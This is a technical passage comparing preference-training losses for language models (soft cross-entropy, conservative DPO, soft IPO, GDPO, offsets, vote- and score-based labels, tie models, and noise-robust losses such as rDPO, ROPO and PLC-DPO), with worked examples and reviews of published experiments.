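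### Soft cross-entropy and conservative DPO

The most direct choice is the soft cross-entropy used earlier to find the target gap, which puts p in place of the hard label. Its derivative with respect to Δ is β(σ(βΔ) − p), and training moves Δ in the opposite direction, with a push of

β(p − σ(βΔ))

The push for the necklace pair starts at 0.02 and falls to zero when the gap reaches 8.47. If training on other pairs widens the gap beyond that point, the push becomes negative and narrows it again. At a gap of 20, the push is −0.018, almost as strong as it was at the start.

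Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, is the special case that uses one smoothing rate, ε, for the whole dataset, so every winner gets a label of 1 − ε. With ε at 0.1, the target gap is 22 for every pair, whether the raters were unanimous or split. With ε at 0.3, the gap is 8.47, which suits the necklace pair but is far too small for two answers that differ only by a typo.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* uses the name "cDPO" for soft cross-entropy with a separate p for each pair, so its cDPO results don't apply to the version with a fixed rate.

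### Soft labels in IPO

IPO reads each record forwards and backwards. With a soft label, the forward reading has a gap of Δ and a label of p, and the backward reading has a gap of −Δ and a label of 1 − p. The average of the two squared losses is

½[(Δ − p/τ)² + (Δ + (1−p)/τ)²] = (Δ − (2p−1)/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²)

The last term doesn't depend on Δ, so the target gap is (2p−1)/(2τ). With τ at 0.1, the target for the necklace pair is 2, compared with 5 for a hard label. The push is 2(2 − Δ), which becomes negative and reduces the gap when Δ rises above 2.

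This target is linear in p, so it stays stable near certainty. Nine votes in ten give a target of 4 and ten in ten give 5, whereas the target for soft cross-entropy jumps from 22 to infinity. However, soft IPO barely separates a 90% preference from a 99% one.

Reported values of β also need careful reading here. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* gives the IPO loss with β both multiplying the gap and dividing the target. If that formula is taken literally, the target gap for a hard label is 1/(2β²), which is 50 when β is 0.1.

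### Geometric averaging

The same paper proposes a different use for p. In the DPO loss, it replaces the winner's probability with a weighted geometric average of both answers' probabilities, π(y1)^p × π(y2)^(1−p). The loser's probability becomes π(y1)^(1−p) × π(y2)^p, and the method averages the reference model's probabilities in the same way.

Write d1 and d2 for the two answers' log-ratios, log(π/πref), so that Δ = d1 − d2. The new gap is

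[p·d1 + (1−p)·d2] − [(1−p)·d1 + p·d2] = (2p−1)(d1 − d2) = (2p−1)Δ

The resulting loss, called GDPO, is

−log σ(β(2p−1)Δ)

GDPO is DPO with β multiplied by 2p − 1, which gives the necklace pair an effective β of 0.04. The derivation drops the constants that would make the averages probability distributions, so GDPO is better understood as a way of weighting pairs than as a model of raters.

For the loss −log σ(β(2p−1)Δ), the negative gradient with respect to the gap Δ is β(2p−1)σ(−β(2p−1)Δ). At the start of training, Δ = 0 and this equals β(p − ½), the same as for soft cross-entropy. The two gradients differ once Δ moves away from 0.

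| Push on Δ | Δ = 0 | Δ = 8.47 | Δ = 20 | Δ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, hard label | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.012 | 0.0007 |
| Soft cross-entropy | 0.020 | 0 | −0.018 | −0.029 |
| GDPO | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.0048 |

For any p above 0.5, GDPO keeps widening the gap without limit. The value of p affects only how quickly the gap grows, so labels of 0.51 and 0.99 have the same infinite target.

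At large gaps, GDPO has a larger gradient than DPO, because its smaller effective β makes the gradient fade more slowly. If Δ were the only adjustable parameter and both losses trained it in small steps, the gap would be smaller under GDPO until both gaps reached about 30, and larger after that. If training stopped when the gradient fell to 0.0006, the tolerance used earlier for hard labels, the gap would be about 105 under GDPO and 51 under DPO. GDPO therefore keeps the gap for a divided pair smaller than DPO does only if training is short enough.

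The losses also differ on exact ties, where p is 0.5. GDPO has no gradient on a tied pair, so training on other pairs can move its gap freely. Soft cross-entropy pulls the gap back to zero, which restores the reference model's ratio between the two answers' likelihoods. The likelihoods need not be equal, though the GDPO paper describes this as forcing them to be balanced.

Applying the same averaging to IPO gives the loss ((2p−1)Δ − 1/(2τ))². Its target is 12.5 for the necklace pair and 5 for a unanimous vote, so a divided vote would move the policy further than a unanimous one. GIPO, the loss printed in the paper, instead keeps the hard-label target and multiplies the squared error by (2p−1)². This makes more sense, although it doesn't follow from the averaging.

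### Offsets and matched margins

A developer can also subtract an offset, δ, from the margin:

−log σ(βΔ − δ)

ODPO, or DPO with an offset, uses this form to account for how strongly raters preferred the winner. The push is βσ(δ − βΔ). If the developer sets δ to the necklace pair's log-odds, 0.847, the push starts at 0.07, compared with 0.05 for a hard label, and falls to 0.05 only when the gap Δ reaches 8.47.

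Any positive offset, like SimPO's γ, moves the policy further than a plain hard label would. This holds even when raters are divided on a pair, though the extra movement is smaller than when they mostly agree. Offsets therefore make much more sense for recording a rating of "much better" than for recording doubt.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, also start from differences in quality but turn them into soft labels. If m is the difference between two answers' quality scores, their method, MMPO, sets

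p = σ(γm)

and uses soft cross-entropy. The target gap is then γm/β, the same as for distilling a reward model whose reward gap is γm. The parameter γ plays the role of rater consistency, κ. With γ at 0.847, a one-point difference in score gives a label of 0.7 and a target of 8.47, and a three-point difference gives 0.93 and a target of 25.4.

Unlike an offset, a matched margin has a finite target and shrinks the gap when it exceeds that target. But Kim and colleagues choose γ by validation accuracy, which depends only on which answer the model ranks higher. This procedure therefore doesn't ensure that a label of 0.7 means seven in ten people would agree.

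### An experiment on everyday plans

The strongest evidence against soft cross-entropy comes from the paper that introduced GDPO. Its main experiment used Plasma Plan, a dataset of everyday goals, such as going to see a movie, each with a human-written plan. The researchers had PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, write a second plan for each goal, which gave them about 60,000 training pairs.

An instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2-L then compared the two plans in each pair. The researchers took p from its token probabilities, averaged over both orders of the plans. Many of the resulting labels had moderate confidence, whereas the same model's labels for the original Reddit and Anthropic datasets were mostly close to 0.5 or 1. For DPO, they rounded each p to a hard label.

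They trained a smaller model, PaLM 2-XS, with each loss. PaLM 2-L then judged its plans against GPT-4's on 861 test goals. They repeated the experiment on two subsets of about 30,000 pairs with fewer confident labels. "Skewed" excludes pairs with labels of about 0.8 or higher, and in "Stairs" the number of pairs falls steadily as confidence rises.

| Win rate against GPT-4 (%) | Plasma Plan | Skewed | Stairs |
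|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 24.5 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| DPO | 66.2 | 67.6 | 65.9 |
| Soft cross-entropy | 35.7 | 44.6 | 46.2 |
| GDPO | 72.4 | 72.4 | 68.9 |

On the full data, soft cross-entropy's win rate was about half of DPO's, even though it used more information about each pair. GDPO used the same information and beat DPO by six points.

The gap between soft cross-entropy and DPO was much smaller elsewhere. Against PaLM 2-L's own plans, soft cross-entropy won 76.0% of comparisons and DPO won 83.2%. On versions of the Reddit and Anthropic data with new answer pairs, the two losses had win rates against GPT-4 within 1.5 points of each other, and GDPO was 0.7 to 3.6 points ahead of DPO. Soft labels hardly affected IPO on Plasma Plan, where its win rate was 30.4% with them and 31.5% without. When the researchers trained on helpfulness and harmlessness data together, soft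 cross-entropy beat DPO on both.

The pattern across the subsets is also hard to interpret. The paper attributes the poor performance of soft cross-entropy to moderately confident labels. But against GPT-4, soft cross-entropy did better on the two subsets with fewer confident labels, while against PaLM 2-L it did worse on them. Each setting had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

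### Is there an objective mismatch?

The researchers also tested how well each policy predicted preferences, using σ(βΔ) as the prediction. With every loss, the policy did well on pairs like those in the training data. The DPO policy's accuracy was 94.0% on these pairs, but it fell to 61.6% on pairs containing GPT-4's plans and 66.3% on pairs containing GPT-3.5's. The policy trained with soft cross-entropy was the most accurate on average, although it wrote much worse plans than the DPO policy.

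Soft cross-entropy fits the distribution of preferences, but a model generating text at temperature 0 picks the most probable token at every step. A policy can therefore predict preferences well while its most probable output remains poor, which the paper calls an objective mismatch.

A small simulation illustrates the argument. It has 100 possible actions, with rewards that rise steadily from one end to the other. The training data have two peaks, one of them in the low-reward region. The policy trained with soft cross-entropy still peaked in that region, whereas DPO and GDPO moved probability to the high-reward region.

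The mismatch is real, but the simulation doesn't show that soft cross-entropy causes it. With accurate labels, soft cross-entropy recovers the true rewards, and the simulation then computes the best policy for those rewards under a KL penalty of fixed strength β. If that policy stays near the data, the penalty is too strong for the developer's purpose. DPO avoids this problem because it treats every label as 1, which exaggerates the rewards and has much the same effect as lowering β. A developer using soft cross-entropy could lower β directly.

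The same explanation fits the plans. A gap of 8.47 spread evenly over a preferred plan of 100 tokens raises the probability of each token by about 9%, which changes the most probable token only where two candidates were nearly tied. Soft cross-entropy would leave many outputs close to the starting model's, which is consistent with a win rate between those of the starting model and DPO.

A run with a smaller β would test this explanation, but the paper compares β values from 0.1 to 0.5 only for DPO and GDPO. GDPO did best at 0.3 and DPO at 0.1, the lowest value tested, so DPO might also have improved with a smaller β.

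The main results use these different settings, with β at 0.3 for GDPO and 0.1 for the other two losses. For a pair with p at 0.7, the initial push is 0.06 for GDPO, 0.05 for DPO and 0.02 for soft cross-entropy. With p at 0.9, GDPO's push is 0.12, three times that of soft cross-entropy. An adaptive optimiser would reduce this difference, but the comparison still changes both the loss and the strength of the push.

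The choice of judge is another problem. PaLM 2-L produced the training labels, helped to select the best checkpoint and judged the final plans. A policy that had learned its biases would score well even if people disliked the plans. PaLM 2-L agreed with human judges on 81.3% of the test pairs that compared its own plans with GPT-3.5's, so the training labels and the final judgments could share many errors.

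Length may be one such error. The paper's sample plans for collecting dirty laundry have three steps with soft cross-entropy, six with DPO and seven with GDPO. Those for accepting an online survey have six, eight and eleven. Two examples can't establish a pattern, but the judge's instructions asked for complete and informative plans, and the researchers didn't control for length.

GDPO's lead over DPO is more credible than its lead over soft cross-entropy, because the researchers tried several values of β for both GDPO and DPO. GDPO also beat DPO with two other models, Gemma 2B and 7B, by 1.7 to 4.9 points when each method's plans were compared with PaLM 2-L's.

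Later evidence doesn't suggest that soft cross-entropy generally fails. Sun and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, included a form of it, the cross-entropy towards the judge's reward gap, which finished within about three points of DPO at both model sizes. Soft labels didn't help there, but they did far less damage than on Plasma Plan.

### Turning vote counts into labels

These experiments took p from a model. When a developer has votes from raters instead, the obvious value for p is the share who chose y1. With few votes, this share is unreliable, and it is still 1 if they all chose y1.

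Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, use a Bayesian estimate instead. Before seeing any votes, they assume that the true share follows a Beta(c, c) distribution. With c at 1, every share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After v1 votes for y1 and v2 for y2, the distribution becomes Beta(v1 + c, v2 + c), and its mean is

p = (v1 + c)/(v1 + v2 + 2c)

Given the prior, this estimate has the smallest expected squared error. Setting c to 1 is the same as adding one imaginary vote to each side.

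| Votes for y1 and y2 | Observed share | VPO label | Target gap at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.667 | 6.9 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.7 | 0.667 | 6.9 |
| 70 and 30 | 0.7 | 0.696 | 8.3 |
| 10 and 0 | 1 | 0.917 | 24.0 |

The label can then be used in soft cross-entropy, which gives a method called VDPO, or in soft IPO, which gives VIPO. Both methods always have finite targets. A single vote and a seven-to-three split produce the same label. This is reasonable for a pair considered on its own, because the single vote is weak evidence of a possibly strong preference.

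The estimate is less suitable when the model learns from many similar pairs. Suppose each pair has a true share of 0.7 and a single vote. Seven pairs in ten are then labelled 0.667 and the other three 0.333, for an average of 0.567. The original votes, recorded as 1 and 0, would average 0.7. For a model that pools the pairs, the target gap is therefore 2.7 instead of 8.47. The imaginary votes protect a model that memorises individual pairs, but they make the target too small for one that generalises across them.

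Cho and colleagues tested VPO on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which contains Reddit comments and their scores. In one thread about reducing the sugar in recipes, the four comments have scores of 101, 15, 14 and 9. VPO gives the first comment a label of 0.91 against the last, but gives the second only 0.52 against the third, whereas ordinary DPO would give both pairs a label of 1.

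These scores come from people voting on individual comments rather than comparing pairs. Reddit readers can vote for both comments or see only one of them, and a comment that more people see can collect more votes without being better. In another thread, one comment has a score of 6,018 and another has 21, so VPO gives the pair a label of 0.996 and a target gap of 56.

GPT-4-Turbo compared the answers of each trained LLaMA 7B model with those of the model before preference training. These results are for prompts from AlpacaFarm, a general set of instructions.

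| Win rate (%) | Ordinary | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 32.7 | 24.2 |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 | 35.0 | 25.0 |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.3 | 52.1 | 45.2 |
| IPO | 51.9 | 48.5 |
| VDPO | 55.4 | 49.6 |
| VIPO | 51.7 | 49.7 |

DPO made the model much worse, and VDPO avoided most of that damage. But without using any vote counts, conservative DPO with ε at 0.3 achieved more than four-fifths of VDPO's gain over DPO. This suggests that most of LLaMA's gain on this dataset came from weakening the training signal, and that the individual labels added a few points. Every method used β at 0.1, so DPO might also have avoided the damage with a better setting.

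For Pythia 2.8B, VDPO's lead over DPO was about one point or less, which is within the stated uncertainty for ordinary win rates. Fixed smoothing made this model worse on AlpacaFarm. The best smoothing rate therefore seems to depend on the model as well as the raters.

Cho and colleagues also applied VPO to UltraFeedback, which has GPT-4's scores instead of votes. They treated 2 to the power of each score as a vote count, so scores of 8 and 7 become 256 and 128 votes and give a label of 0.67. At scores this high, the imaginary votes barely affect the label, so it is close to σ(0.69 × score difference), which is MMPO's formula with γ at 0.69. On AlpacaFarm prompts, VDPO beat DPO by 3 points in ordinary win rate, but DPO was ahead by 1.6 points when the judge controlled for length.

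### Labels from scores

Kim and colleagues tested MMPO on the same two sources of feedback. They measured results with MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores a model's conversations from 1 to 10.

| MT-Bench score, Gemma 7B | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.84 | 6.84 |
| DPO | 7.40 | 6.49 |
| DPO without close pairs (best cutoff) | 7.07 | 7.08 |
| MMPO | 7.53 | 7.23 |

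On SHP, DPO again left the model worse than before training, while MMPO improved it. Removing pairs with a score difference of five or less achieved about 80% of MMPO's gain over DPO. A crude way of trusting the labels less therefore gave much of the benefit, as fixed smoothing did in the VPO experiment. On UltraFeedback, however, removing close pairs made DPO worse, so those pairs contained useful information.

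Conservative DPO scored 7.12 on UltraFeedback with ε set to 0.1 or 0.2, below both DPO and MMPO. MMPO outscored DPO on UltraFeedback by only 0.13 points for Gemma 7B, 0.01 for Gemma 2B and 0.17 for Llama 3 8B, and the paper gives no error bars.

MMPO's clearest benefit was better calibration. Kim and colleagues compared the policies' predicted preference probabilities with labels from several existing datasets, including human comparisons collected by Anthropic and OpenAI. The calibration error was 0.198 for DPO and 0.097 for MMPO. In the third epoch of training, DPO's margins on validation pairs rose sharply and its MT-Bench score fell, while MMPO's margins stayed moderate and its score rose. Finite targets would be expected to have this effect, though a developer could also have avoided the drop in DPO's score by stopping after the second epoch.

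### Estimating confidence during training

Most datasets have one vote per pair and no scores. For these, *Enhancing Language Model Alignment* (Huang, Sharma and Mao, 2024) describes confidence-aware label smoothing (CALS), which estimates confidence from the policy's record of correct and incorrect predictions.

They first ask how much to smooth a single vote if the developer knows p. With a smoothing rate of α, a vote for y1 becomes a label of 1 − α and a vote for y2 becomes α. No smoothing gives the right gradient on average but a noisy one. Full smoothing, with α at 0.5, removes the noise and all the information along with it. The expected squared error in the gradient is proportional to

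p(1 − α − p)² + (1−p)(α − p)²

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives α = 2p(1−p), which is 0.42 for the necklace pair. A second measure of error, which counts only whether the gradient is exactly right, gives α = min(p, 1−p), which is 0.3 for the same pair. In a simple logistic regression with known probabilities, the second formula had the lower average test loss, and Huang and colleagues based their method on it.

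Since p is unknown, the method sorts the pairs into bins by how confident the policy's prediction is. It then counts how often the recorded label contradicts the prediction in each bin and uses that fraction as α for new pairs in the bin. The developer chooses the starting value for the count. The method needs almost no extra computation because DPO already calculates the predictions.

Suppose a bin contains many pairs like the necklace one, each with a single vote, and the policy correctly predicts that y1 will win. The labels contradict it 30% of the time, so α is 0.3. Votes for y1 become 0.7 and votes for y2 become 0.3, with an average of

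0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

The target gap is 3.2, well below the 8.47 for the true share. Huang and colleagues derive the general formula for the target share, 1 − 2p + 2p² for any p above 0.5, and describe the result as conservative. The method counts disagreement twice, because the split votes already limit the target before any smoothing. Like VPO's imaginary votes, it reduces the error from a single vote but introduces a bias when the model sees many votes.

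Memorisation can have the opposite effect. During the first pass through the data, the policy predicts each label before training on it, so contradictions between its predictions and the labels give a fair estimate of disagreement. On later passes, it may have memorised the labels. Contradictions then become rarer and the smoothing weakens, even though smoothing is most useful when the model is overconfident.

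The researchers trained Zephyr-7B and StarChat2-15B on preference data from UltraFeedback and Orca. CALS won more comparisons against DPO than it lost, both with GPT-4 as the judge and with the reward model ArmoRM. On Zephyr-7B, CALS also beat DPO at each fixed smoothing rate they tried, and the value it started from had little effect. These results are encouraging for single-vote data, but the experiments don't measure whether the estimated confidence matched real disagreement among people.

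### Ties

When a rater declines to choose, a developer can discard the tie, record it as a label of 0.5, or change the preference model so that a tie is a third possible outcome. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) derives two losses that take the third approach.

The first uses Rao and Kupper's 1967 model, in which raters declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold, α. The probability that y1 wins is σ(βΔ − α), the probability that y2 wins is σ(−βΔ − α), and the remaining probability is that of a tie. Chen and colleagues set α to log 3 (about 1.1), so that two equally good answers tie half the time. The model is the three-category version of the ordinal regression that Afsharrad and colleagues later used for finer preference scales.

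For a pair with a clear winner, the tie model's loss is the same as ODPO's with a fixed offset. The offset can therefore be read as setting how likely a tie is. With an offset of 0.847 and a gap of zero, each answer wins with probability 0.3, and the remaining 0.4 is the probability of a tie. ODPO never trains on ties, so its data can't be used to check that figure.

The second loss uses Davidson's model from 1970:

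P(y1 wins) = 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ) + 2νe^(−βΔ/2))

Here ν sets how common ties are. Chen and colleagues use ν = 1, which again makes equally good answers tie half the time. At that value the denominator is (1 + e^(−βΔ/2))², so

P(y1 wins) = σ(βΔ/2)²

P(tie) = 2σ(βΔ/2)σ(−βΔ/2)

The model now works like two independent votes with half the usual margin. If both votes favour y1, it wins, and if they split, the result is a tie. The losses for the two outcomes are

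−log P(y1 wins) = −2 log σ(βΔ/2)

−log P(tie) = −log σ(βΔ/2) − log σ(−βΔ/2) − log 2

Both losses equal twice the soft cross-entropy with β halved, apart from the constant log 2, when a win is labelled 1 and a tie 0.5. A developer can therefore get the same training signal from ordinary soft labels, as Christiano and colleagues did for ties in 2017.

Suppose six of the ten necklace raters had voted for the short answer, two had voted for the long one, and two had called it a tie. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side gives a label of 0.7. The target gap is 8.47 for soft cross-entropy at β = 0.1 and 16.9 for Davidson's model. The difference comes entirely from halving β.

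Chen and colleagues tested the losses on translation and summarisation. For translation, they drew 32 versions of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with an automatic metric, BLEURT. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. When they included the tied pairs in training for ordinary DPO with hard labels, performance fell at nearly every level of KL divergence. With either tie model, performance matched that of DPO trained only on clear pairs, and the policy stayed closer to the reference model.

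DPO trained without ties was extremely confident, in one direction or the other, about many pairs of held-out Chinese–English translations that were nearly equal in quality. With β at 0.1, its margin on tied pairs averaged only 0.7, but the standard deviation was 13.2. The Rao–Kupper version had an average of 0.0 and a standard deviation of 1.3.

The experiment compares the tie models with hard labels and with leaving the ties out. It does not test ordinary DPO with ties labelled 0.5, which would show whether Rao and Kupper's model adds anything beyond a soft label. The ties also did not come from raters. In the summarisation task, the researchers used a DPO model to pick the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt. A pair that divides people sharply could also have a small margin, and a label of 0.5 would treat it the same way as two summaries that nobody can tell apart.

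## What if the recorded label is wrong?

Some recorded labels are errors that reverse the rater's judgement, and the developer should correct them. Others, like the three votes for the long necklace answer, accurately record a minority view and belong in the data. Losses that correct for wrong labels need a way to distinguish the two.

### One split, several explanations

If a share P of raters prefers y1 and each label has a probability ε of being the wrong way round, the expected recorded share is

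(1−ε)P + ε(1−P) = ε + (1−2ε)P

A recorded share of 70% fits many combinations of P and ε.

| Flip rate ε | True share P | Target gap at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 11.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 16.1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | no finite value |

In the top row the raters disagree and nobody has made a mistake, whereas in the bottom row they all agree and three in ten labels are wrong. Collecting more votes makes the 70% more precise but provides no evidence for one row over another.

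Telling mistakes from differences in taste requires evidence beyond the recorded labels. A developer can show the same pair to the same raters again, because raters usually repeat a choice based on taste but rarely repeat a slip. Test pairs with an obvious answer also give an estimate of ε, though raters may make fewer mistakes on those than on difficult pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that most disagreement comes from differences in taste, which suggests that the upper rows are more realistic for open-ended requests.

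### Two losses from the same assumption

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes that label errors occur at random, at the same rate for every pair, and that the developer knows the rate. These assumptions lead to two quite different losses.

Let y1 be the recorded winner and write u for the margin βΔ. The record can show y1 because the rater preferred y1 and the label is correct, or because the rater preferred y2 and the label flipped. Adding the two probabilities and taking the negative logarithm gives the exact likelihood loss:

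−log[ (1−ε)σ(u) + εσ(−u) ]

The conservative DPO loss, which smooths every label by ε, is an upper bound on this exact loss because it averages the logarithms of the two probabilities instead of taking the logarithm of their average.

The other loss starts from a different requirement. When averaged over the random flips, it should equal the DPO loss on the correct label. Write L₊ for −log σ(u), the DPO loss if the recorded label is right, and L₋ for −log σ(−u), the loss if it is wrong. Suppose the new loss is aL₊ + bL₋. If y1 really is the winner, the average over flips is

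[(1−ε)a + εb] L₊ + [(1−ε)b + εa] L₋

The first bracket must be 1 and the second must be 0. Solving the two equations gives a = (1−ε)/(1−2ε) and b = −ε/(1−2ε), so the loss is

[ (1−ε)L₊ − εL₋ ] / (1−2ε)

Chowdhury and colleagues call this robust DPO, or rDPO. With ε at 0.1 it is 1.125L₊ − 0.125L₋.

The next table shows the weight each loss gives to a pair. In ordinary DPO, this weight is σ(−u). At u = −4, the policy gives the recorded winner only a 1.8% chance of being the better answer.

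| Gradient weight, ε = 0.1 | u = −4 | u = 0 | u = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.88 | 0.40 | −0.08 |
| Exact likelihood | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| rDPO | 1.11 | 0.63 | 0.14 |

Both rDPO and the exact likelihood assume that one label in ten is wrong, but rDPO gives the label that the policy confidently contradicts about nine times as much weight.

The exact likelihood uses the policy's prediction as evidence about each label. If 10% of labels are wrong and the policy gives the recorded winner a 1.8% chance, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the label is an error at 0.1 × 0.982 / (0.1 × 0.982 + 0.9 × 0.018), or 86%, so the label has little effect on the gradient. A label's gradient weight is highest, at 0.5, when the policy gives the recorded winner a 25% chance, and it shrinks as that chance falls further.

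rDPO doesn't try to find the wrong labels. It compensates for them across the dataset. Among ten similar pairs, nine have correct labels and one pushes the policy the wrong way, so rDPO makes every label push harder, by ε/(1−2ε), or 0.125. If u is now the margin in favour of the true winner, the average push is

0.9 × (σ(−u) + 0.125) − 0.1 × (σ(u) + 0.125) = σ(−u)

This is the push DPO would give with clean labels. It relies on the model treating the ten pairs as similar, whereas the exact likelihood relies on the policy's predictions being roughly right.

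With many votes, the two losses are lowest at the same point. If 70% of the recorded votes favour y1 and ε is 0.1, that point is where σ(u) is 0.75, a gap of 11.0 at β = 0.1. Chowdhury and colleagues criticise the exact likelihood as biased because its average differs from the clean DPO loss. The average does differ, but the minimum is in the right place if the policy can represent the true preferences. Conservative DPO moves the minimum away from the right place because it mixes another 10% of reversed labels into the recorded votes, which lowers the share to 0.66 and the gap to 6.6.

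rDPO has no finite minimum on a single hard label, because it is the soft cross-entropy with a label of 1.125 and no prediction can exceed 1. DPO has no finite minimum either, but its loss and weight both approach zero as u grows. rDPO's weight never drops below 0.125, and its loss falls without limit, to about −1.25 at u = 10 and −2.5 at u = 20. A policy that memorises individual pairs would therefore overshoot faster under rDPO than under DPO.

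### How well rDPO works

Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on how much average reward rDPO loses compared with the best policy. For a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in d fixed features (up to normalisation), trained on n pairs, the loss is at most of the order of

(1/(1−2ε)) × √(d/n)

rDPO therefore needs about 1/(1−2ε)² times as many pairs to match DPO trained on clean labels. This is 1.6 times at a 10% flip rate, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. The proof assumes that the reference model's answers cover the features well. It also restricts the parameters to a fixed range, which rules out the runaway margins described above.

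The main experiment used film reviews from IMDb. GPT-2-large continued the opening of each review, and a sentiment classifier's score served as the true reward. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward, so every label was right, and then reversed 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 training steps on the noisy labels, rDPO had an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. Standard DPO scored 0.88 on the noisy labels, conservative DPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82.

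The flip rate in Anthropic's helpful-harmless data is unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values and chose 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. With Llama-2-7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, rDPO improved the starting model's win rate by 51.2%, DPO by 45.8% and conservative DPO by 39.2%. They reported no error bars and ran conservative DPO with the flip rate chosen for rDPO.

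*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) re-tested these losses on a newer model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The study reversed up to 30% of about 20,000 UltraFeedback labels and set the error-rate parameter in rDPO and conservative DPO to the true rate. A reward model then compared each policy's answers with those of DPO trained on the unaltered labels. At a 10% flip rate, rDPO won 49.4% of comparisons and ordinary DPO won 45.9%, so rDPO recovered most of the performance lost to the flipped labels. At 30%, rDPO won 40.0% and DPO won 34.5%, so rDPO recovered only about a third of the loss. Conservative DPO did worse than DPO at every flip rate. The test conditions favoured rDPO because the errors were random and their rate was known, as its theory requires.

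### Losses that don't need the flip rate

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, object to the way DPO gives its largest weights to the labels that the policy contradicts most. They replace the weight σ(−u) with

[4α/(1+α)²] × σ(−u) × [1 + ασ(u)]

where α is at least 1 and the constant in front keeps the maximum at 1. With α at 6, the weight is 0.98 at the start of training and 0.53 at u = −4. The corresponding loss is the DPO loss plus α times σ(−u), multiplied by the same constant.

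ROPO also removes data. It alternates between training the policy and discarding the fixed fraction of pairs with the highest loss. It generates new answers to the prompts from the discarded pairs so that those prompts aren't lost.

Loss doesn't reliably identify wrong labels when raters are divided. Liang and colleagues calculate how accurate a DPO policy must be for a wrong label to have a higher loss than a correct one. If 30% of labels are wrong and raters split six to four, the policy's predictions must be within four percentage points of their final values, which is hard to achieve halfway through training.

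In tests on three datasets with Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, reversing 40% of the labels lowered ROPO's win rate by no more than 4%. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) later reported more mixed results in *PLC-DPO*. ROPO beat ordinary DPO in 59.6% of comparisons after training on clean UltraFeedback data, but across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark its win rate averaged only 46.7% and fell as low as 12.7%.

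The extra term in ROPO, σ(−u), belongs to a family called symmetric losses, which Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use on their own. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(u) + ℓ(−u) equals a constant, K. For σ(−u) the constant is 1. With flips, the average loss becomes

(1−ε)ℓ(u) + εℓ(−u) = (1−2ε)ℓ(u) + εK

Random errors scale down the loss and add a constant, but they don't change where its minimum is. The developer only needs to know that the error rate ε is below one half.

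However, a symmetric loss discards the size of a preference. If a share P of raters prefers y1 and there are no errors, the average sigmoid loss is P − (2P−1)σ(u). For any P above one half, this keeps falling as u grows, so the loss pushes u toward infinity whether the majority is 51% or unanimous. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the loss still ranks the answers correctly, and that a correct ranking is enough to improve on the reference model if the data cover every pair of answers. A symmetric loss therefore suits data with one right answer per pair and many labeling errors. On the necklace pair, it would push the probability of the long answer to zero.

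Nishimori and colleagues also consider errors that favour one side. Suppose y1 is truly better in 80% of pairs and those labels are all correct, but half of the labels in the other 20% are wrong. Randomly swapping the order of the answers turns this into a uniform flip rate of 10%. But their example of a real one-sided bias, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's, breaks the theorem's condition that each error rate stay below 50%, because that annotator is wrong every time GPT-4's answer is worse. The labels would be the same if GPT-4's answers really were always better, so no loss function can correct them.

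### Clean, flipped or tied

PLC-DPO (posterior label correction) treats every label as possibly clean, flipped or tied, with a separate loss for each possibility. For a clean label, it uses the DPO loss, −log σ(u). For a flipped label, it uses the same loss with the answers swapped, −log σ(−u). For a tie, it uses log(1 + e^|u|), which pulls the margin u towards zero.

The weights of the three losses depend on the policy's margin for the pair. The method normalizes this margin by subtracting the running average of all margins and dividing by their running standard deviation. A high normalized margin shifts weight to the "clean" loss, a low one to the "flipped" loss, and one near zero to the "tied" loss. Training starts with plain DPO, because an untrained policy's margins carry no information, and then gradually introduces the correction. The correction is strongest on pairs where one weight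 is much larger than the other two.

Subtracting the average margin can produce evidence against a label even when the policy agrees with it. Suppose the average margin is 2, the standard deviation is 2 and a pair has a margin of 0.5. The margin is positive, so the policy ranks the two responses as the label does, but the standardised margin is −0.75, which counts as evidence of a flip. Unless the starting weights favour "clean" strongly enough, the method leans towards reversing the label.

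Across the 57 combinations, PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons against ordinary DPO trained on the same data, and rDPO came next with 55.5%. Most comparisons used a reward model as the judge. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, PLC-DPO beat DPO 56.75% of the time on AlpacaEval 2, almost the same as ROPO's 56.5%. On the 80 Vicuna questions, PLC-DPO's win rate was 61.25% and ROPO's was 55%, but with so few questions the standard error is more than five points.

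Reversing labels seems to matter more than neutralising them. In tests on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the full method averaged 59.0%. Removing the flipped state lowered this to 51.6%, while removing the tied state lowered it to 57.6%. Only down-weighting uncertain pairs gave 53.4%.

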